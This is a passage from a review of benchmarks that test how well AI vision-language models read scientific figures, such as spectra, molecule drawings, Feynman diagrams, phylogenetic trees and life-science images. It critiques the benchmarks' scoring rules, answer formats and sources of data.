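A few low scores on structures are also hard to explain by poor chemistry skills. Random guessing would get about 20 of the 80 questions right, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B got none. Claude 4 Sonnet got 13 (16%), while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 82%. It seems more likely that the models formatted their answers wrongly or that the program failed to extract them correctly.

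It's also unclear what the lowest scores in the table measure, because Yang and colleagues define the forward and inverse problems in two opposite ways. In their main findings, a forward problem means predicting a spectrum from a molecule, but in their error analysis it means inferring a molecule from spectra. The second definition fits the marking rules better, because an answer without an image scores zero if the reference answer is an image, and 16 of the 23 models scored zero on the inverse problems. If those problems ask for a plotted spectrum, most models probably failed because they couldn't draw one. The average of 20.3% on forward problems would then be the better guide to how well models work out a structure without multiple-choice options.

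### SpecVQA: spectra as they appear in papers

*SpecVQA* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses 620 figures from the scientific literature, some with several panels and some at low resolution. They cover seven types of spectrum: NMR, infrared, Raman, mass, ultraviolet-visible and two X-ray methods used mainly on solids. The questions are about what a figure shows, so the answer doesn't have to be a molecule. Of the 3,100 questions, 2,080 are descriptive (for example, "Where is the strongest peak?") and 1,020 require comparison, counting, calculation or explanation.

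Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 78.7% averaged over English and Chinese versions of the questions. GPT-5 scored 70.6% at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 59.4%. These are models from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Letting a model reason before it answers helped with the reasoning questions but hardly at all with the descriptive ones. With its thinking mode on, ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 gained 10.6 points on the English reasoning questions but only 1.9 on the descriptive ones. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B beat the ordinary version by 10.9 points on reasoning and 1.4 on description. These models therefore seem to have a separate difficulty with reading plots, which more reasoning does little to fix.

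The prompt may have lowered the reasoning scores, because it includes instructions to answer only from what is directly visible and not to "infer, reason, or speculate", although a third of the questions require inference. Using OpenAI's o4-mini to mark all the answers is another problem, because it was one of the models tested and had drafted questions alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro. Experts corrected the drafts, but as with RxnBench, o4-mini's suggestions may still have influenced the test.

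Shen and colleagues also accept numerical answers within 5% of the reference, which does not suit how chemists use spectra. The tolerance works well in the ester example, because 5% of 4.1 ppm is only 0.2 ppm. But for the infrared band of 2-hexanone at 1716 cm⁻¹, an answer of 1650 would count as correct, although a chemist would expect a band there to come from a different kind of compound, such as an amide. In a mass spectrum, 85 would be accepted in place of 88, although a difference of one unit can matter. One printed figure has an axis running from about 530 to 545, so any position on it would be within 5% of the correct one. The descriptive scores may therefore overstate how precisely the models read spectra.

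A separate part of SpecVQA tests how well models read plots and requires almost no knowledge of chemistry. A model is given a plot and must write out the coordinates of each curve. A program then measures how far these points lie from the true curve, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. The table compares these scores with percentage accuracy on the English questions.

| | Curve extraction | Descriptive questions | Reasoning questions |
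|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 74.0 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 76.5 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5 (high setting for the questions) | 0.84 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| o4-mini | 0.82 | 71.4 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.41 | 46.6 | 31.8 |

A model can miss a small peak and still score 0.9, because the score averages over the whole curve and much of a spectrum is flat baseline. Shen and colleagues also scored each model on its single worst deviation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 0.70 on that measure. When a model returned the wrong number of curves, they matched the ones they could and averaged the valid results, so some omissions probably didn't lower the score.

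A low score doesn't always mean that a model reads curves poorly, either. Shen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to write out curves in full, and it scored 0.41. When they trained it to write only the points needed to redraw the curve, about 7% of the original length, it scored 0.98. The full version probably failed because it was too long for the model to finish. They say their model also does better on the questions, but it doesn't appear on their leaderboard.

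### SpecX: a test of peak lists

*SpecX* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026; not the SeePhys team) describes a far larger collection of 1.7 million molecules with simulated spectra. About a million of these molecules are for training and testing specialist programs. Two smaller sets are for language models, one of 4,496 molecules with seven kinds of simulated spectra and one of 432 molecules with measured mass and ultraviolet-visible spectra. An ultraviolet-visible spectrum shows which colours of light a compound absorbs, but little about most of its structure.

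Xiang and colleagues gave every model only text in this test, according to their appendix, although they call it a test of multimodal models and their main text mentions images of spectra. The text was a peak list for NMR and mass spectra, and for the others a long row of numbers giving the height of the curve at fixed intervals. Two of the three models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-3B, don't accept images. The scores therefore don't measure whether a model can read a plotted spectrum.

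The proton NMR lists also include the splitting pattern and the number of hydrogens for each signal. For one of ethyl acetate's signals, a model would be given something like "4.1 ppm, quartet, 2 hydrogens". The model only has to assign the signals and work out the molecule's structure.

The models nearly always failed at this. DeepSeek-V3 did best, naming the exact molecule in 1.5% of cases from proton NMR, carbon NMR and mass spectra together. GPT-4.1-mini, the third model, reached 0.8%. Allowing ten attempts raised DeepSeek-V3's score to 4.2%. All three models scored zero on the measured spectra, which is unsurprising because they had to work from mass and ultraviolet-visible spectra without a molecular formula, a task that would often defeat a human expert too.

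The models did better when asked only which functional groups were present, but the accuracy figures are misleading because most molecules lack most groups. Qwen2.5-3B scored 86% on mass spectra by answering "no" for every group. Xiang and colleagues therefore also report the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present groups that it identifies. Qwen's F1 score was zero, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.38 on proton NMR.

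A model could get a perfect score on functional groups without being able to tell ethyl acetate from methyl propanoate, because the two contain the same groups by the definitions in SpecX.

### General models against specialists

Specialist programs do far better on SpecX than general language models, partly because they were given more information. Xiang and colleagues trained a small network on the spectra of about 800,000 molecules. It identified the exact molecule in 59.0% of cases when given the same three kinds of spectra as DeepSeek-V3, plus the molecular formula, which the researchers withheld from the language models. In the ester example, the formula alone gives the number of atoms and the degree of unsaturation.

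The comparison on functional groups is fairer, because neither model received the formula. A model trained on proton NMR had an F1 score of 0.72, nearly twice DeepSeek-V3's 0.38, though they were tested on different molecules. Training clearly matters, but the trained model's skill is partly limited to familiar chemistry. Its accuracy in predicting structures fell from 59.0% to 29.7% when the test molecules had core frameworks absent from its training data.

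SpectraLLM falls between the two kinds of model. Su and colleagues started from a general language model, Qwen3-32B, and trained it on peak lists drawn from a collection of about 940,000 molecules. It receives no formula and no pictures. In place of exact matches, they report mainly how similar the proposed molecule is to the correct one. A program breaks both molecules into small overlapping fragments and calculates

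similarity = shared fragments / all distinct fragments in the two molecules.

Two molecules with 20 fragments each, 10 of them shared, would score 10/30, or 0.33.

SpectraLLM's average similarity score was 0.42 with three kinds of NMR spectra, and 0.49 when it also had infrared and mass spectra. Two molecules of equal size that score 0.49 share about two thirds of their fragments. That is well short of identifying a compound, and the score can't be compared directly with SpecX's 59.0%, which is a rate of exact matches.

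| | Input | Formula given? | Trained on spectra? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Proton NMR, carbon NMR and mass peak lists | No | No | 1.5% exact |
| SpecX network | The same | Yes | Yes | 59.0% exact |
| SpectraLLM | Peak lists for three kinds of NMR | No | Yes | 0.42 similarity |
| SpectraLLM | The same, with infrared and mass | No | Yes | 0.49 similarity |

Without the extra training, Qwen3-32B wrote a valid SMILES string less than 1% of the time. Su and colleagues conclude that it essentially couldn't connect spectra with structures. But the model may also have had trouble with the answer format, so the result doesn't establish how much chemistry it knew.

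### Pictures against peak lists

Su and colleagues also came closest to a direct comparison of pictures and peak lists. In an earlier design, a vision-language model read the plotted spectra and wrote a provisional SMILES string. A second language model then used that string and any mass spectrum to produce the final answer. The table gives the similarity scores for this design and for SpectraLLM, which reads peak lists directly. HSQC is a form of NMR that shows which hydrogens are attached to which carbons.

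| Spectra supplied | Pictures | Peak lists |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Raman | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Ultraviolet-visible | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| These three together | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Proton NMR | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Carbon NMR | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| HSQC | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| All three kinds of NMR | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Mass spectrum (a list in both designs) | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The model did much better with peak lists than with pictures when it had several spectra to combine. With proton NMR alone, it scored twice as high with pictures, according to Su and colleagues' table. This contradicts their statement that peak lists did better on every measure and dataset.

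One possible reason is that these lists contain much less information than the ones in SpecX. They give the position and height of each peak, but not the splitting pattern or the number of hydrogens. Instead of "quartet, 2 hydrogens", a model would get four nearby positions and have to group them, whereas in a plot the four peaks form an obvious cluster. "Peak list" can therefore mean anything from a table of raw positions to a nearly finished interpretation, and a benchmark needs to specify which.

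Besides having to read the plots, the picture design had to reduce everything in them to one provisional SMILES string, so a mistake at that stage would mislead the second model. This handicap would be greatest with several spectra, where peak lists had their largest lead. Both designs received mass spectra as text and scored almost the same on them, which suggests that their final stages were about equally good. The experiment still can't separate the accuracy lost in reading the plots from the accuracy lost in passing on only a SMILES string.

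The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight, because Su and colleagues report SpectraLLM's score for infrared, Raman and ultraviolet-visible spectra combined as 0.34 in this comparison and 0.46 in another experiment. A cleaner test would ask one vision-language model the same questions about spectra shown as plots and as lists, with no intermediate SMILES. None of SpectrumBench, SpecVQA and SpecX does this.

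### Which ability each design tests

The benchmarks do isolate some of the abilities that the ester problem requires, though never for the same molecules.

| Design | Reading the plot | Assigning peaks | Assembling a molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecVQA, curve extraction | Yes | No | No |
| SpectrumBench, basic features | Yes | A little | No |
| SpectrumBench, peak assignment | Yes | Yes | No |
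| SpecX, functional groups | No | Yes | No |
| SpecX and SpectraLLM, structure from peak lists | No | Yes | Yes |
| SpectrumBench, choice of structure | Yes | Yes | Only choosing among four |

Curve extraction is the cleanest test of reading, and identifying functional groups from peak lists comes closest to testing assignment alone. None of SpectrumBench, SpecVQA and SpecX tests assembly alone. In such a task, the model would receive the correct fragments, for example OCH₂CH₃, CH₃ and CO, and have to join them. NMR2Struct, a specialist program that Su and colleagues used for comparison, was trained on a similar task before it was given any spectra, so writing one for general models should be feasible.

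Subtracting one score from another, such as SpectrumBench's structure score from its feature score, doesn't reliably show how much of the difficulty comes from the chemistry, because the questions also differ in their molecules, types of spectrum and answer options. Still, several results indicate that misread plots can't be the only obstacle general models face in identifying a compound. These models extract many features correctly from a picture, yet they almost never name the molecule when given a list of its peaks.

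### Simulated and measured spectra

Simulated spectra make large benchmarks possible because a program can calculate the spectrum of any molecule without anyone having to make the molecule. But calculated spectra are usually cleaner than measured ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that measured spectra also depend on the solvent, the instrument and the temperature.

Simulation may also raise the scores of specialist models. The NMR spectra in SpecX all come from one program, which calculates them by fixed rules. A network trained on 800,000 spectra from that program and tested on more of them could partly learn to reverse those rules. Its score of 59.0% might then drop sharply on spectra measured in a laboratory. SpecX can't test this because its measured set has no NMR spectra.

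Three models scored lower on measured mass spectra than on simulated ones. DeepSeek-V3's F1 score for functional groups was 0.29 with simulated spectra and 0.12 with measured ones, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 0.27 to 0.13. SpectraLLM's similarity score was 0.18 on simulated spectra, compared with 0.15 and 0.13 on two collections of measured ones. These results suggest that measured spectra are harder, but each comparison uses different molecules, and the measured sets may contain more difficult molecules.

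DiffMS, another specialist program that Su and colleagues compared with their own, is an exception to this pattern. It scored 0.15 on the simulated mass spectra, 0.16 on one measured collection and 0.07 on the other. Its developers had trained it on the measured collection where it scored higher, so familiarity with a type of data can apparently matter as much as whether the data are measured or simulated.

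Su and colleagues also added artificial noise to clean spectra, so the clean and noisy tests used the same molecules. Given clean infrared, Raman and ultraviolet-visible spectra together, SpectraLLM scored 0.34. Mild noise in the Raman spectrum alone lowered this to 0.25, and severe noise lowered it to 0.08. But noise in the ultraviolet-visible spectrum raised the score to about 0.40, which is hard to explain unless that spectrum was misleading the model or the clean score was unusually low.

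The comparison has not been made for plotted spectra. SpecVQA uses published figures for its questions and generated figures for its extraction task, so a difference between the two scores could come from the task as well as the source of the figures. Xiang and colleagues list comparing simulated and measured spectra of the same molecules as future work.

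## Tests that ask for the whole structure of a figure

Most questions about a figure concern one part of it, such as the height of a peak or the group at the end of a bond. Other tests require the model to convert the whole figure into a machine-readable format, such as a SMILES string for a drawing of a molecule or a Newick string for a picture of a phylogenetic tree. Transcribing a drawn molecule takes far less chemistry than deducing one from its spectra, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from misreading the figure.

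One mistake anywhere makes the whole answer wrong, so small error rates add up, as in MaCBench's multi-step tasks. If errors are independent, a model that reads each bond correctly 99% of the time will get a 40-bond molecule entirely right only 67% of the time, compared with 96% for a model that reads each bond correctly 99.9% of the time. These tests can therefore separate good models that would score about the same on simpler questions, but a low score can also make a model seem worse at reading figures than it is.

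### From a drawing to SMILES

Chemists call this task optical chemical structure recognition and had specialist programs for it long before vision-language models existed. Patents and older papers often show a molecule only as a drawing, which a database can't search by structure.

One molecule can have many SMILES strings, so a marking program has to put the model's string and the answer key into canonical form before comparing them. *MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph* (2026) describes how the chemistry software RDKit does this by converting each string into a set of atoms and bonds, then writing a new string from them by fixed rules. If RDKit can't interpret the model's string, the program marks the answer wrong.

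Researchers also differ on how much of the stereochemistry must match. Under the strictest rule, the answer must have the right configuration at every stereocentre and the right geometry at every double bond (whether the groups at its two ends are on the same side). Under a looser rule, double-bond geometry doesn't count, and under the loosest, no stereochemistry does. A model that gives D-alanine for a drawing of L-alanine fails under the first two rules and passes under the third.

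*MolSight* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the open model Qwen3-VL to read molecules and tested it on 5,000 drawings. The larger version, released in July 2026, got 83% exactly right. Most of its mistakes were in the stereochemistry (726 of 810 in one run). It was right on 98.9% of the molecules without stereochemical marks and 52.8% of those with them. The published averages imply that about 30% of the test molecules had such marks.

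MolSight, however, receives an SVG file as well as the picture. The file describes the drawing as text, listing the atom labels, the bonds and their positions. According to the paper's appendix, RDKit generated both the image and the file from the correct SMILES string, although Wang and colleagues describe the file as derived from the image. When they trained the unmodified Qwen3-VL on the same task, it scored 46% with the file alone and 50% with both the file and the picture. Drawings in old patents come with no such file, so the 83% doesn't show how well MolSight would read them.

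The general models in that comparison are old, and GPT-4o scored only 1%. *ChemVLR* (2026) includes newer ones. On two sets of drawings, Gemini 3 Flash scored 61% and 64%, GPT-5-mini scored 5–6% on both, and the ChemVLR model, which was trained on chemical images, scored about 84% and 93%. The scoring was more lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it had the same molecular fragments as the key. The usual way of comparing fragments ignores wedges.

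Scores also vary greatly between collections of drawings. In the ChemVLR comparison, the open model InternVL3.5-14B scored 69% on one set and 7% on the other. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026) tested specialist programs and chemical vision-language models on the same images with the same marking rules, and no system came first on every set. One model, trained mostly on real images, scored highest on both a collection from the University of Birmingham (89.8%) and one from American Chemical Society publications (59.8%). An accuracy figure for "reading molecules" therefore means little without knowing where the drawings came from.

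### MolDraft: from a drawing to a three-dimensional molecule

To simulate a molecule, chemists need the 3D coordinates of every atom. In *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models drawings of 300 molecules to convert into these coordinates. Their benchmark, MolDraft, came out in December and includes 70 natural products, which are mostly intricate organic molecules, and 201 molecules that contain a metal.

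The models had no internet access, but they could look at the drawing, write and run code, and view the molecule they had built from any angle. They could also "relax" the molecule, using a quick quantum-chemical calculation to move its atoms to more stable positions.

A program then checked whether the molecule had the right atoms, bonds and stereochemistry, and whether the groups around a metal (its ligands) were at roughly the right angles. It accepted any shape the molecule could take by rotating around its bonds. The first two columns of the table give the percentage of molecules that passed every check, and the other columns give the number of failures among all 300.

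| | All | Natural products | Wrong atoms | Wrong bonds | Wrong stereo-chemistry | Wrong ligand angles | No answer or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.0 | 88.6 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 21 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.7 | 85.7 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 24 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.0 | 84.3 | 25 | 5 | 8 | 39 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.7 | 87.1 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 45 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.0 | 67.1 | 35 | 17 | 26 | 32 | 10 |
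| GPT-6 Sol | 52.3 | 55.7 | 78 | 7 | 26 | 27 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0 | 67.1 | 52 | 11 | 9 | 23 | 55 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.7 | 52.9 | 81 | 14 | 13 | 20 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26.3 | 34.3 | 136 | 19 | 18 | 18 | 30 |

GPT-6 Astra built 62 of the 70 natural products correctly, although most have several stereocentres and one wrong centre was enough to fail. The best general models can evidently get most wedges right when given time and tools.

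Some of these molecules are famous, though, so a model might recognize one and recall its structure. While working on morphine, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a SMILES string identical to the correct one, possibly from memory, then misread the perspective drawing and submitted the mirror image. Redrawing each natural product as its mirror image would test for recall, because a model relying on memory would still build the natural form.

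The weaker models failed mostly by including the wrong atoms, and the instructions may be part of the reason. The models were told to "include all explicit hydrogens", but the checker also required the hydrogens that the drawing leaves out. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and have reworded the instructions for future runs.

The best models' most common failure was getting the angles around a metal wrong, which isn't always a reading error. Claude Opus 5.5 connected the atoms of one rhodium compound correctly, but then relaxed the structure without holding the arrangement around the metal fixed, and one of the ligands moved out of place. GPT-6 Astra would score 92% if these angle failures counted as passes, but that would overstate how well it reads figures, since a model can also get the angles wrong by misreading which ligands are opposite each other.

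The nine models did worse on larger molecules, averaging 69% on those with up to 51 atoms and 43% on those with at least 108. If the risk of error were the same for every atom, a model that scored 95% on molecules of 40 atoms would score about 84% on molecules of 140. GPT-6 Astra's score fell further, from 95% to 76%, but the molecules also differed in kind.

Two failures show how a model can misread a drawing and not notice. In the drawing of malayamycin A, GPT-6.1 Sol missed two bold bonds that fix the configuration of two stereocentres. It built all four possible versions, calculated their energies and submitted the most stable one, which was wrong. The calculation couldn't identify the version in the drawing, which may well be a less stable one. In the drawing of aplysistatin, Claude Fable 5.1 read a hashed bond as a solid wedge, then checked its structure against its own description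 of the drawing, which contained the same mistake. It would have had to look at the picture again to catch the error.

Small differences between models on MolDraft are not very informative, because each model tried each molecule only once. When Xu and colleagues took away GPT-6.1 Sol's tools for viewing and relaxing molecules, its score fell from 242 to 234 out of 300. It solved 23 molecules only with the tools and 15 only without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

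### FeynmanBench: from parts to connections

Feynman diagrams, used in particle physics, represent particles as lines that meet at points called vertices. As in a structural formula, the meaning depends on the connections rather than the exact positions. *FeynmanBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on about 2,000 of these diagrams. Software generated both the diagrams and the correct answers.

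For each diagram, the model had to list the vertices and the internal lines and state how they connect. It then had to assign a momentum to each internal line and write the full formula that physicists use to calculate the probability of the process. Each of the five answers got its own mark. The table gives the percentage correct on four of them for seven of the models.

| | Diagrams tested | Vertices | Internal lines | Connections | Full formula |
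|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 272 | 84.2 | 77.6 | 45.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 539 | 85.7 | 70.5 | 33.6 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 742 | 94.7 | 84.5 | 16.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,021 | 65.2 | 42.5 | 19.2 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 2,051 | 72.6 | 49.0 | 15.2 | 1.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 2,046 | 79.1 | 44.3 | 13.3 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,052 | 31.4 | 16.6 | 5.9 | 1.5 |

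The study's most reliable finding is that every model scored lower on connections than on vertices, often by a wide margin. The paper's summary gives scores of 70–95% on local parts, 13–17% on topology and near zero on the full formula, but the topology range fits only four of the 19 models. Three scored well above it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above it, and the other eleven scored below it.

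GPT-5.5's lead is partly due to easier diagrams. To save money, Wang and colleagues tested it on a subset they describe as matching the full benchmark, but their breakdown for the momentum task covers only two of the five levels of complexity. The published scores imply that about 36% of GPT-5.5's diagrams had no closed loops, compared with 5% of the full set. On diagrams without loops, GPT-5.5 got the momentum right 57.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 56.9% of the time, while their overall momentum scores were 39.3% and 12.6%.

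Other results are hard to believe. Kimi K2.5 scores 52.3% on momentum in one table and 0.2% in another. Claude Opus 4.7 found the right vertices less than half as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would normally be the weaker model. Formatting or some other problem with the set-up may have caused some of the low scores.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle isn't visual perception but keeping track of the whole diagram consistently. They found that models often gave numbers that could not all be right. In any connected diagram,

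loops = internal lines − vertices + 1,

so a diagram with two vertices and one internal line has no loops. A model that reports one loop for it has made a mistake that it could have caught without looking at the picture again.

But they also found that models often misread two lines that merely cross on the page as lines that meet at a vertex. The data don't show how much each problem contributed. Without text-only scores, they also don't show how many answers came from memory. The sample prompt names the particles, an electron and a positron that turn into a muon and an antimuon. In the simplest textbook diagram of this process, a single photon joins the two pairs, and a model could describe that diagram without seeing any picture.

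The marking adds further uncertainty. A panel of three AI judges marked the connections, the momentum and the formula, and agreed with human markers on 91% of 100 samples. An error rate near 9% is large when most models score below 20%. A program could check the connections by comparing the two graphs exactly, much as RDKit does with molecules.

### Scoring a reconstructed tree

Newick strings, like SMILES, can't be compared directly, as *Phylo2Vec* (2023) points out. Biologists often use the Robinson–Foulds distance instead, which for rooted trees counts the clades that appear in only one of the two trees. It leaves out single species and the group of all species, because every tree of the same species contains them.

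Suppose the correct tree is `((A,B),(C,D))`, which has the clades AB and CD.

| Model's answer | Clades in the answer | Unshared clades | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| `((D,C),(B,A))` | CD, AB | None | 0 |
| `(((A,B),C),D)` | AB, ABC | CD, ABC | 2 |
| `((A,C),(B,D))` | AC, BD | AB, CD, AC, BD | 4 |

The first answer is the same tree with its branches rotated, so it gets a perfect score. The second has one of the two clades right, and the third has neither. Dividing each distance by the maximum, which is 4 here and 2(n − 2) for n species, puts the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

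A common version of the measure ignores the root, so a benchmark that used it could miss a serious error. *Reconstructing Cell Lineage Trees from Phenotypic Features with Metric Learning* (2025) defines the distance by how cutting each branch divides the tips into two groups. In both `((A,B),(C,D))` and `(((A,B),C),D)`, when the root is ignored, cutting the one internal branch separates A and B from C and D. The distance between the trees is therefore 0, although C is closer to D in the first tree and to A and B in the second.

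The Robinson–Foulds distance can also penalize a single misplaced species very heavily. In a ladder-shaped tree of 20 species, species 1 and 2 are closest relatives, species 3 branches off just before them, and so on up to species 20. If a model moves species 1 to the far end but gets everything else right, it gets the worst possible score, because every clade in the correct tree includes species 1 and the model's tree reproduces none of them.

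The quartet distance is less sensitive to a single misplaced species. It is the number of groups of four species whose relationships differ between the two trees, again ignoring the root. In the ladder example, 80% of the groups don't include species 1 and so remain correct. Reporting both distances would help distinguish a model that misplaced one species from one that misread the whole tree.

Guessing the whole tree is hopeless if the species names give nothing away. Two species have only one possible rooted tree. A third can join it in three places, a fourth in five, and each further species has two more places than the one before. For ten species, the number of trees in which every node splits in two is

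1 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 13 × 15 × 17 = 34,459,425.

Without roots the numbers are smaller, but *PhyloVAE* (2025) still counts 10,395 trees for eight species.

A model that reads only the labels, from top to bottom, would have much better odds of guessing the tree, because species in the same clade are next to each other on the page and only 4,862 trees of ten species fit any given order. It would still almost never get the whole tree right, but it would get some clades right by grouping neighbours. A fair test would therefore compare each model with a program that knows the order of the labels and places the brackets at random.

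Two searches of preprints in December 2026 found no test in which a general vision-language model must convert a picture of a phylogenetic tree into a Newick string. The searches did not cover journals or the wider web, so such a test may exist. DISSECT and VIALS (a benchmark that also covers molecules, gels and cell images) include trees, but both use questions about them.

### Treemble: connecting marked nodes

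Biologists need this conversion because many papers publish a tree only as a picture. Allard and Kumar (2025) say in *Treemble* that writing out the Newick string by hand takes hours even for a tree of about 50 species. In their program, also called Treemble, the user clicks on the nodes, and the program works out how they connect from their positions alone.

For a tree drawn with its root on the left, such as `(A,(B,(C,D)))` with A at the top and D at the bottom, it works like this:

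1. The user marks every node as either a tip or an internal node.
2. The program starts with the internal node furthest to the right, which here joins C and D.
3. It considers all the nodes further to the right that don't yet have a parent. From these it picks the nearest one above (C) and the nearest one below (D), measuring only the vertical distance, and connects both to the internal node.
4. It moves left to the next internal node. C and D now have a parent, so the nearest candidates are B above and the C–D node below.
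5. At the root, it connects A and the node that joins B to the C–D group. Every other node now has a parent, and the program writes the Newick string.

The horizontal distance between two connected nodes gives the branch length. For a circular tree, the program uses the distance from the centre and the angle in place of the horizontal and vertical positions. If a node has three or more branches, the user has to connect them by hand.

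Allard and Kumar tested Treemble on pictures of ten simulated trees with 25 species each. It recovered the topology of all ten, and the branch lengths were off by 0.6% on average. But a person had marked the nodes, so the result shows only that the program's method of connecting them works.

The 2026 version also includes a neural network that finds nodes automatically. Allard and Kumar trained it on more than 500 published figures that people had marked by hand. They say it saves users a lot of time but isn't accurate enough to work unaided.

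Missing one node can make other connections in the tree wrong. If the network overlooked the node that joins C and D, the program would connect B with C and leave D without a parent. Treemble highlights nodes without a parent so that the user can find the mistake, but a fully automatic system would have to detect and correct it without a user's help.

In an ordinary phylogenetic tree, finding the nodes seems to be harder than connecting them, at least for software. This differs from Wang and colleagues' view of Feynman diagrams, where lines can cross and curve, so a reader has to follow them. Branches in a tidy tree don't cross, and a node's position is enough to determine what it connects to.

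A vision-language model that can run code might read a tree in the same way, by estimating where the nodes are and using a short program to work out how they connect. For Treemble, Allard and Kumar already provide a customized version of ChatGPT that reads the species names from the picture, though the user still checks the spelling.

### When part of the structure is enough

A model that can't reproduce a figure may still answer useful questions about it. People often work out whether B is more closely related to C or to A by following three lines, without writing a Newick string for the whole tree. In the ladder of 20 species, a model that puts one species in the wrong place would still be right about most comparisons, even with the worst possible Robinson–Foulds distance.

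How much an error matters depends on which detail is wrong and what the answer is for. Wang, Pan and colleagues also trained MolSight to estimate molecular weight, and the larger version was off by only 1.6 units on average. Errors in stereochemistry don't matter for that task, because mirror-image molecules weigh the same. They would matter for predicting whether a sample of carvone smells of caraway or spearmint. Nearly every detail matters to someone simulating a molecule or adding a phylogenetic tree to a database, because later calculations will use the whole structure.

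Failing to reproduce a figure is weaker evidence than succeeding. A model that writes the correct Newick string for a tree with random letters at its tips must have read the topology, but one that fails may have either misread the picture or lost track of the brackets. Researchers could separate these causes by describing the same tree in words and asking for the Newick string. If the model succeeds with the description but not with the picture, the notation didn't cause the failure.

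A model may, however, answer an ordinary question correctly without reading the structure at all, as with the tree question in the Vietnamese exam. Running both kinds of test on the same figures would show how often a model answers correctly about a structure it can't reproduce. FeynmanBench comes close, because each diagram has five separately marked answers. But Wang and colleagues published only averages, so readers can't tell how often a model got the momentum right on a diagram whose connections it got wrong.

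## Trees, molecules, gels and cell images compared in one test

Comparing types of figure is safer within one test, where the same models answer under the same rules and one team has produced all the questions. If a model scores 60% on drawings of molecules in one benchmark and 40% on phylogenetic trees in another, trees may be harder for it to read, but the tree questions could also be more advanced, offer no answer options or be marked more strictly. Such differences can change scores a lot. GPT-5.2, for example, scored much lower on Edison Scientific's FigQA2 questions when the figure wasn't supplied.

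*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, August 2026) tests models on seven types of life-science figure, including trees and molecules. It has 161 tasks, each with at least one image, a question and a short reference answer, and none are multiple choice. The team works at Handshake AI, which recruited the benchmark's contributors from its own network of specialists.

Gels and blots separate proteins or pieces of DNA by size, and the position of each band or spot shows how large the molecules in it are. Flow cytometry sends cells past a laser one at a time and plots each cell by its brightness. Scientists then draw boundaries, called gates, around the groups they want to count. A plasmid map shows a small piece of DNA, usually a ring, with its genes and the places where enzymes cut it. The protein figures mostly show which parts of a protein touch a smaller molecule. The cell-counting images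 include fluorescent cells, blood smears and bacterial colonies.

### Where the tasks came from

Thirty-one contributors wrote and reviewed the tasks, each within their own field. Of these, 87% had doctoral-level training and 74% had more than six years' experience as researchers in the life-science industry. The contributors took images from unpublished experiments and open-access papers, and generated some trees, plasmid maps and blots with scientific software. Experts checked that the generated images looked realistic. Lau and colleagues don't give the share of each image type that came from software.

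A second expert, and often a third, answered each task without seeing the original answer. Answering took 16 minutes on average, including writing a justification. Another reviewer checked that the question was clear and that the image contained enough information to answer it. The team kept a task only if the experts' answers agreed or the experts later reached a consensus.

This rule gives VIALS a more trustworthy answer key than the Vietnamese exam questions have, but it also removes images that experts read differently. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a separate set of 100 laboratory tasks in November 2026, describes ambiguous images as part of everyday work. Experts are more likely to disagree about a faint band on a blot than about the branching order of a neatly drawn tree. If the VIALS team dropped more blots than trees for this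 reason, the remaining blots are easier than those in a working laboratory, which slightly skews the comparison between blots and trees.

The agreement rule also means that VIALS has no useful human score. Tasks were kept only if experts agreed on the answer, so experts would get nearly all of them right, and Lau and colleagues don't report how often the second expert matched the first before any discussion. They call the tasks straightforward for scientists in the right field, who can answer by simply viewing the image. But sixteen minutes is a long time to view an image, and at least one answer seems to depend on measurement. In a task on ranking protein bands by intensity, four of the ten models called two bands equal. They were wrong because software had measured one as 5% darker than the other.

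A benchmark can also exaggerate models' weaknesses if its makers discard the tasks that models solve. The ChemArgus team used difficulty as one criterion for keeping problems. Lau and colleagues describe no such rule, but their reviewers graded some model answers while settling the reference answers, so they could have favoured tasks that models failed. The tested models didn't score close to zero, so the team can't have dropped every task those models could solve, but selection against older models would be harder to detect.

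Lau and colleagues had experts rate VIALS tasks that other people had written, to find out whether the tasks resemble professional work. The same experts rated 118 questions with images from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The experts didn't know which benchmark a question came from.

| Experts' ratings | VIALS | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Image looks like professional work | 63% | 22% |
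| Expert meets this type of image daily or weekly | 33% | 14% |
| Interpreting it has commercial or economic value | 81% | 66% |

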